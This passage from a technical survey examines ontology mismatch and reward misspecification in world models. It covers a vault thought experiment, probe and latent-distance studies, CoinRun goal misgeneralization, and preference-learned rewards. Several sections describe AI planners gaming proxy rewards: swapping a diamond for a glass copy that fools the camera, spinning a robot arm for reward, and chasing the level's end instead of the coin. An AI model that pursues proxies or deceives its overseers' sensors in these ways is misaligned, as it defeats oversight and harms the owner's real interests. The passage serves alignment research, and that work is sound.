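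$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_i \beta_i\, w_i \left[\phi_i(A) - \phi_i(B)\right]$$

where $w_i$ is the unknown weight of feature $i$. The robot asks the person to attend only to the features it is unsure about, which sets $\beta_i$ to zero for the others. If both trajectories have the same values on the uncertain features, the right-hand side is zero whatever the weights are, and the answer carries no information. In simulations, starting from an estimate that marked these features as uncertain beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

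How well a feature separates the existing labels may not show whether it is the intended one, which is a reason to collect new labels. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that, by one measure, intended features and the spurious features that accompanied them differed only slightly in how well they separated the labels. In several cases, the spurious features did as well or better.

The question is whether people would agree if they knew all the relevant facts, including those the camera missed. Someone who mistakes glass for diamond will change their answer after talking to the jeweler. Two people who know everything about the jade may still disagree about whether it survived, and they would have to decide what they want "survived" to cover.

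| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the variable? | The model has the information, though the reward may not use it. | The variable is absent or the probe can't read it. If it is absent, labels won't help until someone changes the model or its sensors. |
| Would more correct labels, of a kind people can give, remove the error? | It is ordinary generalization error. | It is ontology mismatch, provided that the fault is in the reward and not in the world model's predictions. |
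| Would informed people agree on the right answer? | There is a right answer for the reward to match. | It is ontology mismatch, because the concept has no settled meaning in this case. |

If the world model mispredicts what a plan will do, training it on recordings of what actually happens will help, but correctly labeling imagined results won't.

### A toy example with 50 extra labels

Suppose the owner of the vault has 1,000 training episodes. Let $d = 1$ if the diamond is present at the end of an episode, and $c = 1$ if the camera shows a diamond. Both are 1 in 600 episodes and both are 0 in the other 400. Two reward heads fit these data:

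$$R_A = d, \qquad R_B = c$$

Each has zero loss. Lee and colleagues define the set of all functions that fit about equally well as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on data like the training data and $\varepsilon$ is small. Setting aside some of the 1,000 episodes as a test set wouldn't help the owner choose, because the two heads agree on those as well.

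A planner now compares two plans. The first is to guard the vault, which gives a 90% chance that the diamond stays in place and on camera. The second is to sell the diamond and bolt a glass copy to the pedestal, so that the camera is certain to show what looks like a diamond. The expected scores of the first and second plans are 0.9 and 0 under $R_A$, and 0.9 and 1 under $R_B$, so a planner that uses $R_B$ sells the diamond.

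The owner can label only 50 more episodes. If one new episode in 1,000 involves a glass copy, a random sample of 50 has a probability of only $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of including at least one. If it includes none, the two heads will agree on all 50 episodes, and the labels won't help the owner choose between them.

Picking 50 episodes on which the heads disagree works much better. If these all involve glass copies and a jeweler inspects each one, $R_A$ matches every label and $R_B$ matches none, so the failure was an ordinary generalization error. A single label would be enough if the jeweler were infallible. If the jeweler were wrong 10% of the time, $R_A$ would still match about 45 labels and $R_B$ about 5.

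Lee and colleagues automate this procedure. They train several heads that all fit the labels but make nearly independent predictions on unlabeled data from the new setting, then request labels where the heads disagree most. For example, if a classifier was trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, one labeled picture of a cow in the desert shows whether it should classify by the animal or the background. In experiments where the intended and spurious features always agreed during training, their method with 4 labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods with 128. But the unlabeled data must include something like a cow in the desert. If no recorded episode contains a glass copy, the vault's two heads may not disagree until the planner proposes one.

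Suppose instead that the labelers see only the camera footage. They label all 50 copies as diamonds, so $R_B$ now matches every label and $R_A$ matches none. Another 5,000 labels from the same people would only add evidence for the wrong head. Training can favor a human simulator in this situation.

The jeweler's labels can't fix the reward if the latent state is identical for a diamond and a glass copy, because no head can then compute $R_A$. After the extra labeling, that state is labeled 1 in 600 episodes and 0 in 50. A head trained to minimize squared error would give it a reward of $600/650$, or about 0.92. If an empty pedestal scores 0, guarding the vault then scores about 0.83 and installing the copy scores about 0.92. The planner still prefers the copy, even though every label is correct.

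Finally, suppose the 50 episodes show a diamond after someone has replaced half of its atoms, and informed judges split 27 to 23 on whether it is still the same diamond. More labels would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't give $d$ a correct value, because the judges already know everything relevant.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, derive a general formula for the uncertainty that remains even with complete human feedback. They describe each episode by its features, here $(d, c)$, and a person's values by a weight for each feature. The person judges an observation by the features they *believe* are present. Ordinary footage leads people to believe either $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$, so their feedback reveals only the sum of the two weights. Someone who cares only about the diamond, with weights $(1,0)$, gives the same feedback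 as someone who cares only about the picture, with weights $(0,1)$. They differ about the glass copy, whose true features are $(0,1)$. The remaining ambiguity is

$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda\left(\ker(\mathcal{E}) \cap \mathcal{V}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ turns weights into feedback, $\Lambda$ turns weights into the true values of episodes, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of weights considered possible. The kernel, $\ker(\mathcal{E})$, contains the changes in weights that leave all feedback the same. In the vault, these are the multiples of $(1,-1)$.

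The ambiguity disappears if combinations of the beliefs that people form can reproduce the true features of every possible episode. One reliable inspection is enough here, because it leads people to believe $(0,1)$. The ambiguity also disappears if the owner is known not to care about pictures, since every weight in $\mathcal{V}$ then has the form $(r,0)$. The system can then use the footage labels, because it can attribute them to the diamond that people thought they saw. For this result, Lang and Forré assume that the features and the person's beliefs about them are already known. In the vault, that would mean knowing most of the translation between the two ontologies in advance.

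### Is the distinction real?

Some researchers think that ontology mismatch is generalization error under another name. A head that accepts the glass copy has drawn the boundary of "diamond" in the wrong place, they argue, and the solution is a more robust classifier. They point to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Pixel changes that people can't see can make an ordinary classifier label a cat as a dog, but to change the label from a sufficiently robust one, the picture has to start looking like a dog. By analogy, an agent maximizing the output of a robust diamond classifier would have to make diamonds. The agent might recognize only the typical gem shape and miss options such as making planets out of carbon, but it would still make a lot of diamond.

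The analogy is promising for mistakes that people can see. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a supposed bird classifier may have learned a strange set of images that includes many obvious non-birds, which people could label. But *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* found that making classifiers more robust to small, irrelevant changes made them worse at noticing small changes that matter. A robust classifier might still read an image as a 3 after someone had altered it into a 5. Robust training can't determine which small differences the owner cares about, so a classifier trained to ignore small changes would be especially likely to miss a good glass copy, which barely changes the camera image.

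The opposite view is that no number of labels can fix an interpretation. The argument comes from mathematical logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation that assigns something to each of its words. Suppose people's labels are sentences such as "the diamond is in the vault in episode 12", and the words can refer only to a network's internal states. Training a read-out then amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the sentences true, and there will usually be many. One might assign the network's representation of eggs to "diamond", as long as it reassigned the other words to match.

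Truth under *some* interpretation, which logicians call model-theoretic truth, is easy to achieve. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes all of them true. A read-out could exploit this by predicting the labelers' answers and then constructing an interpretation of the network to fit, provided the network had enough states. Because it would use those states only as blank tokens, its answers would carry no information about what the network represents. More labels would rule out particular interpretations, but others would always remain.

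*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a similar result about neural networks. It studies a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, replace some activations with values from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. It also reports a 100% match on a language task with randomly initialized models, which had learned nothing.

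The result depends on how flexible the map is, and Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise with linear maps. They also found that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, which suggests that training builds real structure that a read-out can find. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some small networks do have non-linear representations. This somewhat supports using linear maps, but most researchers had been searching with linear methods.

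A general preference for simple interpretations is harder to define. Data don't generally determine a model's latent variables, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) discusses a bias toward low complexity as a way around this, but continuous functions have no well-established measure of complexity. Simplicity may also favor the wrong answer, because $R_B$ depends only on what the camera shows and could easily be simpler to compute than $R_A$.

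The argument from logic establishes that labels can teach a concept only if the learner and teacher share some preference for certain groupings over others. It does not seem to rule out learning from examples, since it would apply equally to children, who do learn the word "diamond", presumably because they find the same groupings natural as the adults who teach them. How far neural networks share this preference is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between diamonds and less tangible things.

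Another objection is that the term "ontology mismatch" combines two problems. Suppose someone talks to an alien about happiness until they share the concept, but the alien doesn't care whether humans are happy. Their ontologies now agree on this point, but the person still needs a way to make the alien act on the concept, which is a different problem from trying to serve someone who believes in ghosts. The right method might depend on the alien. One might obey a clear instruction, another might need rewards for good behavior, and a third might need brain surgery.

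Defenders of the broader term reply that all three methods require someone to pick out only the right concept. The instruction has to cover everything that matters, the rewards have to follow actual happiness, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. A shared concept makes this possible, but someone still has to do it. The reply is convincing about picking out the concept, but none of the three tests addresses whether the alien then cares about happiness, which is a question of motivation.

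The objection still matters in practice because the two problems need different repairs. If the model lacks the concept, engineers need new sensors or a different model. If the model has the concept but the labels don't distinguish it from other concepts, engineers may be able to find it with a probe and base the reward on it, without asking people to judge cases they can't see.

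## Does the representation contain what the goal is about, and does the reward depend on it?

A reward can fail to track the diamond because the latent state carries no information about it, or because that information hardly affects the reward. Several research groups measured these failures in 2026, mostly in small simulated tasks where they could look up the true position of every object.

### Information that the reward barely uses

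*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) studies LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The model compresses each camera frame into 192 numbers and learns to predict the numbers for the next frame, without ever reconstructing the picture. Its planner uses an embedding reward, the squared distance between the predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image.

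To check whether this distance measures anything useful, Hu and colleagues took pairs of frames and compared the distance between their latent states with the distance between their true task states. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, the true state is the agent's position and the block's position and angle. They computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if both distances put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. LeWorldModel scored 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. DINO-WM, a similar planner built on the frozen features of a large pretrained image network, scored 0.70 and 0.46.

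Yet LeWorldModel's representation contained most of the information. Linear probes recovered the Push-T state from it with an average $R^2$ of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 from DINO-WM. On Cube, probes recovered the cube's position from LeWorldModel with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

A variable can be easy to decode but have little influence on distance because a decoder can amplify a faint signal and a distance can't. Take a direction in latent space along which the latent states have variance $\lambda$, and let $c$ and $c'$ be the positions of two independent observations along it, measured from the mean. The expected contribution of this direction to the squared distance between them is

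$$\mathbb{E}[(c - c')^2] = \mathbb{E}[c^2] + \mathbb{E}[c'^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c'] = 2\lambda$$

because both means are zero. Hu and colleagues call this the direction's metric leverage.

Suppose the vault's latent state has two coordinates, the brightness of the room, $b$, and $0.1q$, where $q$ is the diamond's position along a shelf. $b$ and $q$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Brightness then has a leverage of 2 and the diamond a leverage of 0.02, so the diamond accounts for about 1% of the expected squared distance. A decoder can still recover $q$ perfectly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10.

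Suppose the goal image has $b = 0$ and $q = 0$. One plan leaves the diamond where it should be but dims the light to $b = -0.5$, which gives a penalty of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Another leaves the light unchanged but moves the diamond three standard deviations along the shelf, which gives a penalty of $(0.1 \times 3)^2 = 0.09$. The planner chooses to move the diamond because that plan has the smaller penalty.

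Proposition 4.1 of the paper generalizes this example. Choose any number of state variables, any larger number of latent dimensions and any $\delta > 0$, however small. There is then a joint normal distribution of states $q$ and latent states $z$ for which a linear decoder recovers $q$ exactly, the average squared distance between latent states is at least 1, and

$$0 \le \rho\left(\lVert z - z' \rVert^2, \lVert q - q' \rVert^2\right) < \delta$$

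where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The proof shrinks the coordinates that carry the state by a factor $\alpha$. With one state variable and two latent dimensions, the correlation is $(1 + 1/\alpha^4)^{-1/2}$, or about 0.01 for the vault's $\alpha = 0.1$. The proposition establishes that such representations are possible. Whether training produces them is a separate question.

### Changing the distances

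Hu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, adds a term to LeWorldModel's training loss. At each training step they sample 4,096 pairs of frames, compute the squared latent distance and the squared true distance for each pair, and standardize the two lists to get $\tilde{x}_k$ and $\tilde{y}_k$. The new term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{x}_k\,\tilde{y}_k$$

which is smallest when the two kinds of distance are perfectly correlated. The true states come from the simulator, and only training uses them. The planner still sees nothing but images.

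They also trained a control version that uses the same simulator data to train a small extra network to predict the true state from the latent state. This makes the state easier to decode but doesn't directly constrain distances. If planning depended only on decodability, this version should plan as well as SCALE.

The table gives each model's rank correlation, then its success rate with one of two search methods, averaged over five planning budgets.

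| Task | LeWorldModel | With SCALE | With state prediction | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 / 63.9% | 0.77 / 68.3% | 0.18 / 69.1% | 0.70 / 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 / 78.8% | 0.53 / 81.4% | 0.17 / 80.0% | 0.46 / 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 / 64.3% | 0.56 / 70.8% | 0.03 / 68.4% | 0.46 / 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 / 82.5% | 0.77 / 92.7% | 0.41 / 83.3% | 0.85 / 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 / 80.9% | 0.80 / 83.4% | 0.52 / 78.7% | 0.50 / 90.4% |

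SCALE beat plain LeWorldModel on all five tasks with both search methods, though in one case by only 0.3 points. State prediction helped in seven of the ten comparisons, tied in one, and made PointMaze worse with both methods. It scored lower than SCALE on every task except Push-T.

These results support the main claim, but less strongly than the correlations might suggest. Most of the gains are a few percentage points, and each method was trained only twice. On Push-T, state prediction helped as much as SCALE while leaving the correlation almost unchanged. DINO-WM had a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel on that task but planned worse, probably because its prediction error was about eight times as large. Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best candidate. The bound allows for this result because it depends on the world model's prediction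 errors as well as the correlation.

On Cube, LeWorldModel's representation was missing at least one of the state variables. The state includes the gripper's angle, which Hu and colleagues encode as a sine and a cosine. A linear probe for the sine had an $R^2$ of about $-0.26$, worse than always guessing the average, and a non-linear probe did little better. Both SCALE and state prediction raised the linear probe's $R^2$ to about 0.99. Some of the improvement on Cube may therefore have come from adding information that LeWorldModel lacked.

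### Distances that stop growing

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reproduced the figure of 0.13 for Push-T but explained it differently. They re-rendered 4,000 scenes with one thing changed at a time. Moving the block by a pixel shifted the latent state about three times as far as moving the agent by a pixel. Copying only the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the squared distance between the two, so the distance evidently depends heavily on the block.

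But the distance soon levels off. A shift of 32 pixels moves the latent state 88% of the typical distance between two unrelated scenes, so almost all distant pairs look equally far apart. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41. This would explain how LeWorldModel can solve most Push-T episodes with a large search budget, since the benchmark's goals are only 25 steps away. It also means that metric leverage does not fully explain the task where Hu and colleagues' contrast is most striking.

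The leveling-off becomes serious when goals are distant. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room, where an agent moves around an arena divided by a wall with a door. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. Latent distance stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could improve the planner's objective. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

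A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the same latent state with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Singh kept the world model unchanged and replaced only the planner's cost function. Using the distance between decoded positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two recorded frames raised it to 98%, even though the network's estimates tracked spatial distance less accurately. For pairs of states equally far apart, the network's estimate was 24% higher if the wall stood between them, while the distance between decoded positions doesn't account for the wall.

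Singh tested only one environment, with one training run per model, and which of the two repairs worked better depended on the model. On the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while the learned estimate raised it only to 34%. That model's predictions were less accurate, and the learned network performed poorly on imagined states that differed from real ones. Still, in both models a probe had found the variable, while the original cost function used it poorly. *Beyond a single latent space* (Wu et al., 2026) likewise reports that probe accuracy predicted planning success much less well than direct measures of the predictor and planner did.

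### Variables that training leaves out

A world model can fail to record an object because it is small. Many world models, including DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, learn their latent states partly by reconstructing the camera image, and their loss sums the errors over all pixels. A diamond that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a 64-by-64 image takes up about 0.2% of it. The model can often reduce its loss more by drawing the walls slightly more accurately than by drawing the diamond at all.

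To test this, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (*R2-Dreamer*, 2026) built a set of five control tasks in which the important objects are shrunk. In one, the target is a third of its usual size, and in another, the ball is a twelfth. Their model, which learns without reconstructing images, did substantially better than DreamerV3 on these tasks. Randomly shifting the training images, a common way to make a representation more robust, hurt their model here. They measured scores and which parts of the image the agent responded to, but didn't try to decode the small objects from the representations, so DreamerV3 may have kept some information about them in a form that was hard to use.

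Another approach is to reconstruct only the parts of the image that matter. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) train a mask that hides the rest. They consider reward prediction alone too weak a signal for learning what to look at, so they add an objective that has the model infer the agent's last action from the change between two frames. This helped when the background was full of distractions. But the added objective favors things the agent moves, and the model can infer little about the agent's last action from a diamond on a pedestal or a thief walking toward it.

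*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) isolated that weakness. The images in the main experiment are 12 by 12 pixels, with a plainly visible 3-by-3 patch in the corner that is either on or off. The patch's state is random at every step, like a fresh coin flip, and the agent can't affect it. The agent gets a reward only if its action matches the patch, and nothing else in the image affects the reward.

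A model trained to predict its own next latent state dropped the patch because the patch didn't help it predict anything. A linear probe predicted the patch's setting with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. Giving the predictor the agent's actions, or training the model to infer them, didn't help when the actions were random. Enlarging the latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%. The latent states still varied along many dimensions, so the model had not simply failed to learn.

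A model trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch, along with everything else in view. Adding reward prediction to the predictive model also restored the patch, with perfect probe accuracy. With reward labels on only 2% of the steps, accuracy reached 77%. Pendharkar designed these environments to demonstrate the failure, so the results don't show how often it occurs in realistic environments.

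### Models that keep only what affects reward

Training on reward seems to solve the problem, and some world models rely on it much more heavily. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its latent states only to predict rewards, values and a good choice of action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no part of MuZero's loss requires the predicted next state to match anything in the world.

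Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, define

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action $a$, the model supplies the reward and the next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A model can therefore be wrong about the world in any way that leaves these numbers unchanged.

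The freedom this leaves depends on the size of the two sets. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 independent transition probabilities. A model that is correct for two sufficiently different policies and 5 independent value functions may still leave up to 100 of them undetermined, by Grimm and colleagues' bound. With 10 independent value functions, all 180 are determined, so the model has to be exactly right.

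This freedom is usually an advantage because the model spends no capacity on irrelevant details such as wallpaper, but it can be dangerous in the vault. Suppose people label episodes from camera footage, so that a diamond and a perfect glass copy earn the same reward now and in every future the model evaluates. A model that merges the two into a single state is then value equivalent to the true environment, so it makes no errors by the standard it was trained on. Using a jeweler's labels would require retraining the model itself, not just a reward head, because those labels introduce a value function that the merged model gets wrong.

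Real systems may keep more information than they need. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a decoder to reconstruct observations from MuZero's latent states, and the reconstructions were better for board games than for Atari games. But they had added reconstruction to the training, which itself encourages the model to retain detail.

Training the representation on reward can also fail when the system is still learning what the reward is. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that infers its reward from demonstrations. When the losses for reward and value also shaped the latent state, it collapsed in four of five training runs. The learned reward then didn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and total successes fell by more than half. Pendharkar's rewards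 came from the environment and were always right, whereas this robot was learning its reward and its representation together, and each had to be good for it to learn the other.

### Giving the reward head a memory

A latent state can also lose information about something that has gone out of view. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps this information in an explicit memory next to the latent state of a DreamerV3 agent. The agent explores a maze and has to return to landmarks it has seen. Separate networks detect the landmarks and estimate the agent's own movement. The memory provides the current target's direction and distance, whether its position is known, and how long ago the agent last saw it. During imagined play, the system updates the direction and distance as the agent moves.

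The reward head takes this report and the latent state as input. In the larger maze, the full agent scored 30.37, compared with 23.37 for one that gave the report only to the policy and value heads. However, the full agent's reward head also had some extra training on imagined sequences. When both agents had this training, giving the reward head access to the report raised the score from 18.98 to 30.37. In a third environment, with different graphics and movement, the same change added only one point, within the margin of error.

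A more direct test measured whether the reward head predicted a reward when the agent was about to reach a landmark it remembered but couldn't see. Access to the memory raised the score, on the paper's own scale, from 0.154 to 0.587 in the smaller maze. Every version of the agent fed the stored facts into its world model and learned to reconstruct them, so the information had at least reached the latent state. The scores don't show whether the latent state lost the information during imagined play or the reward head failed to read it.

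Stored facts also have to be updated as the agent moves. When Li and colleagues froze the report during imagined play, giving it to the reward head lowered the score from 17.18 to 12.08 in the smaller maze and from 18.52 to 3.37 in the third environment. A landmark that was straight ahead no longer is after the agent turns, so the reward head was using an outdated description.

### Who has to name the variable?

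Few of these failures closely resemble the theoretical problem. In Push-T and Two-Room, a probe finds the variable, nobody disputes where the block or the agent is, and correct data fix the cost function. By the definitions used here, these failures are closer to ordinary generalization error, although the distance was never trained on reward labels. Pendharkar's patch is an ontology mismatch only while the model is frozen, because retraining with a few correct rewards removes the mismatch.

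SCALE, however, depends on a list of the variables that matter. For Cube, the list has nine numbers, including the gripper's angle, encoded so that half a turn counts as no change because the two-fingered gripper looks the same afterward. The exact choice of variables usually made little difference, since using everything the simulator recorded changed success by at most 1.2 points in seven of eight comparisons. But the simulator's programmers had already created a variable for the cube. Li and colleagues' landmark detector also learned from simulator labels. In both cases, people knew what the goal was about and had a machine that could supply its true value, which is what the programmers in Arbital's "unknown representation" problem lack. A tracking device might provide this for the diamond, but it is harder to think of a device that could do so for the happiness of a missing friend.

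Some of the repairs needed less information. Pendharkar needed correct rewards but didn't have to tell the model about the patch. Singh's estimate of the steps between frames learned about the wall from recordings alone, without rewards or positions. But it learned only how long it takes to get from one picture to another, so a perfect glass copy would cause the same error as it does with plain latent distance.

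## Does a learned reward track the intended thing or something that usually accompanies it?

A reward can fail even when the latent state contains the right variable and every label is correct. If the diamond sits on a blue cushion in every recording, a reward head can fit all the labels by detecting the cushion. Researchers have studied this problem in agents that learn from a game's own score, in rewards learned from comparisons, and in general-purpose reward models for robots.

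### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles well, which shows that its skills carried over to the new levels without the intended goal.

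Let $R$ be a reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues treat the agent's goal as something to infer from its path $\tau$. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two goals is

$$\frac{P(R \mid \tau)}{P(R' \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R)}{p(\tau \mid R')} \cdot \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

On the training levels, both goals lead to the same paths, so the first factor on the right-hand side is 1 and we can't tell which goal the agent has by watching it. If the agent runs past the coin on a test level, that factor is small.

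A success rate can obscure whether an agent learned to pursue the intended thing or something that usually accompanies it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun still got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

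When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. By the label test, the original failure is an ordinary generalization error, since the game can supply the correct reward for a coin in any position.

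Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. By their count, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fits "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" equally well. Once the designer decides, a few labeled examples with both objects would convey the decision.

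Labels may not be the only way to separate the candidates. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE (for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") that continued to learn on levels with the coin away from the end of the level, without any reward information from them. It learned to go back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. Unlabeled levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are different things but not which one the designer cares about, so something in the algorithm has to favor the coin.

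In these experiments the reward was always correct, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. A reward head trained on recordings of the original levels could likewise learn to track either the coin or the end of the level. The closest thing to a reward head in Langosco and colleagues' agent is its critic, a network that estimates future reward. They found that the critic had learned to use a location as a substitute for the coin, while the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned from the same rewards to move right.

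### Reward models that pass their tests

When the reward is also learned, errors can arise before the agent starts training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when a reward model comes to depend on a feature that only accompanies the intended one.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They generated attempts that ranged from expert to random, and used the simulator's true reward to decide which of two attempts was better. A network then learned a reward $r$ from 52,326 such comparisons, using the standard assumption that

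$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r(A)$ is the total reward of attempt $A$. Finally, they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

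The reward models passed an ordinary test on held-out data but still led to bad behavior. The learned rewards were higher for the bad behavior than for the good, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain this problem. In the reaching task, for example, the robot that usually failed received an average learned reward of 45.0, while the one that usually succeeded received 3.4.

In the feeding task, nearly all attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to minimize the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth, which becomes negative when the spoon is behind the head, when it should have minimized the absolute distance. Suppose the spoon is 20 cm in front of the mouth, at the mouth, or 20 cm behind it. A reward based on absolute distance gives $-20$, $0$ and $-20$, while a reward based on signed distance gives $-20$, $0$ and $+20$. The two agree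 as long as the spoon stays in front. If 2% of the test comparisons depended on positions behind the head, a model that got all of them wrong could still be 98% accurate.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Its reward model had given joint speed a slight positive weight. This weight hardly mattered in the training data, but if the robot spins fast enough, it can earn more reward from joint speed than from reaching the target.

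Comparing a learned reward directly with the true one can also mislead if the comparison uses the wrong situations. Tien and colleagues trained one feeding reward on perfect comparisons and another on comparisons that included errors. On the training data, the reward trained with errors was closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.136 against 0.165 by their measure. In the situations that arose while robots learned from the rewards, it was farther away, at 0.164 against 0.130.

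The signed-distance error looks like an ordinary mistake. Anyone can see that a spoon behind the head isn't feeding the person, so labeling such attempts should correct it. Tien and colleagues suggest that collecting feedback repeatedly during training may help, though the choice of which labels to request matters more once training optimizes a policy for high reward.

Two other failures that Tien and colleagues report are closer to ontology mismatch. In one, the feeding simulator's default description of the scene leaves out some information about the food. A reward model trained on this description led the robot to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the food on the way. Adding the missing information removed the mismatch, and the learned reward then worked well. A robot trained on the simulator's true reward learned to feed the person even without the extra information, so only the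 reward model needed it.

In the scratching task, the inputs contained all the information needed to identify a scratch. The simulator counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger network, correct comparisons and inputs without irrelevant features, but the reward model still didn't learn what counted as a scratch. Performance improved dramatically when they added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

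This failure is hard to classify. The concept was computable from the inputs, but the network had no variable for it, and extra comparisons of the same kind didn't produce one. Labels for the robot's circling and flailing might have produced one. If they hadn't, this would be a case where the concept has no *accessible* counterpart, even though people easily understand what scratching is.

### Stating a reason for each label

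A comparison conveys at most one bit, but people can often explain their choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use these explanations in a method called ReCouPLe. In their main experiment, a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. Within each training task, the larger cube is always the same color, so a reward model can succeed by relying on color. The test swaps the colors.

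ReCouPLe represents an attempt as a vector $\phi$ and the task description as a vector $g$, and the reward is their product $\phi \cdot g$. A frozen language model turns the stated reason, "the cube is larger", into another vector $u$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

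Training makes $\phi_\parallel \cdot g$ predict the preference on its own. In the stricter version of the method, training also pushes $\phi_\perp \cdot g$ to be equal for the two attempts, so that only the stated reason can account for the choice. Another term keeps the reward from depending only on that reason.

The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly after the color swap, for the task of picking up the larger cube. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

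| Method | Simulator state, 2 tasks | Camera images, 2 tasks | Camera images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, each task separately | 54.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Comparisons only, tasks together | 60.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 62.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
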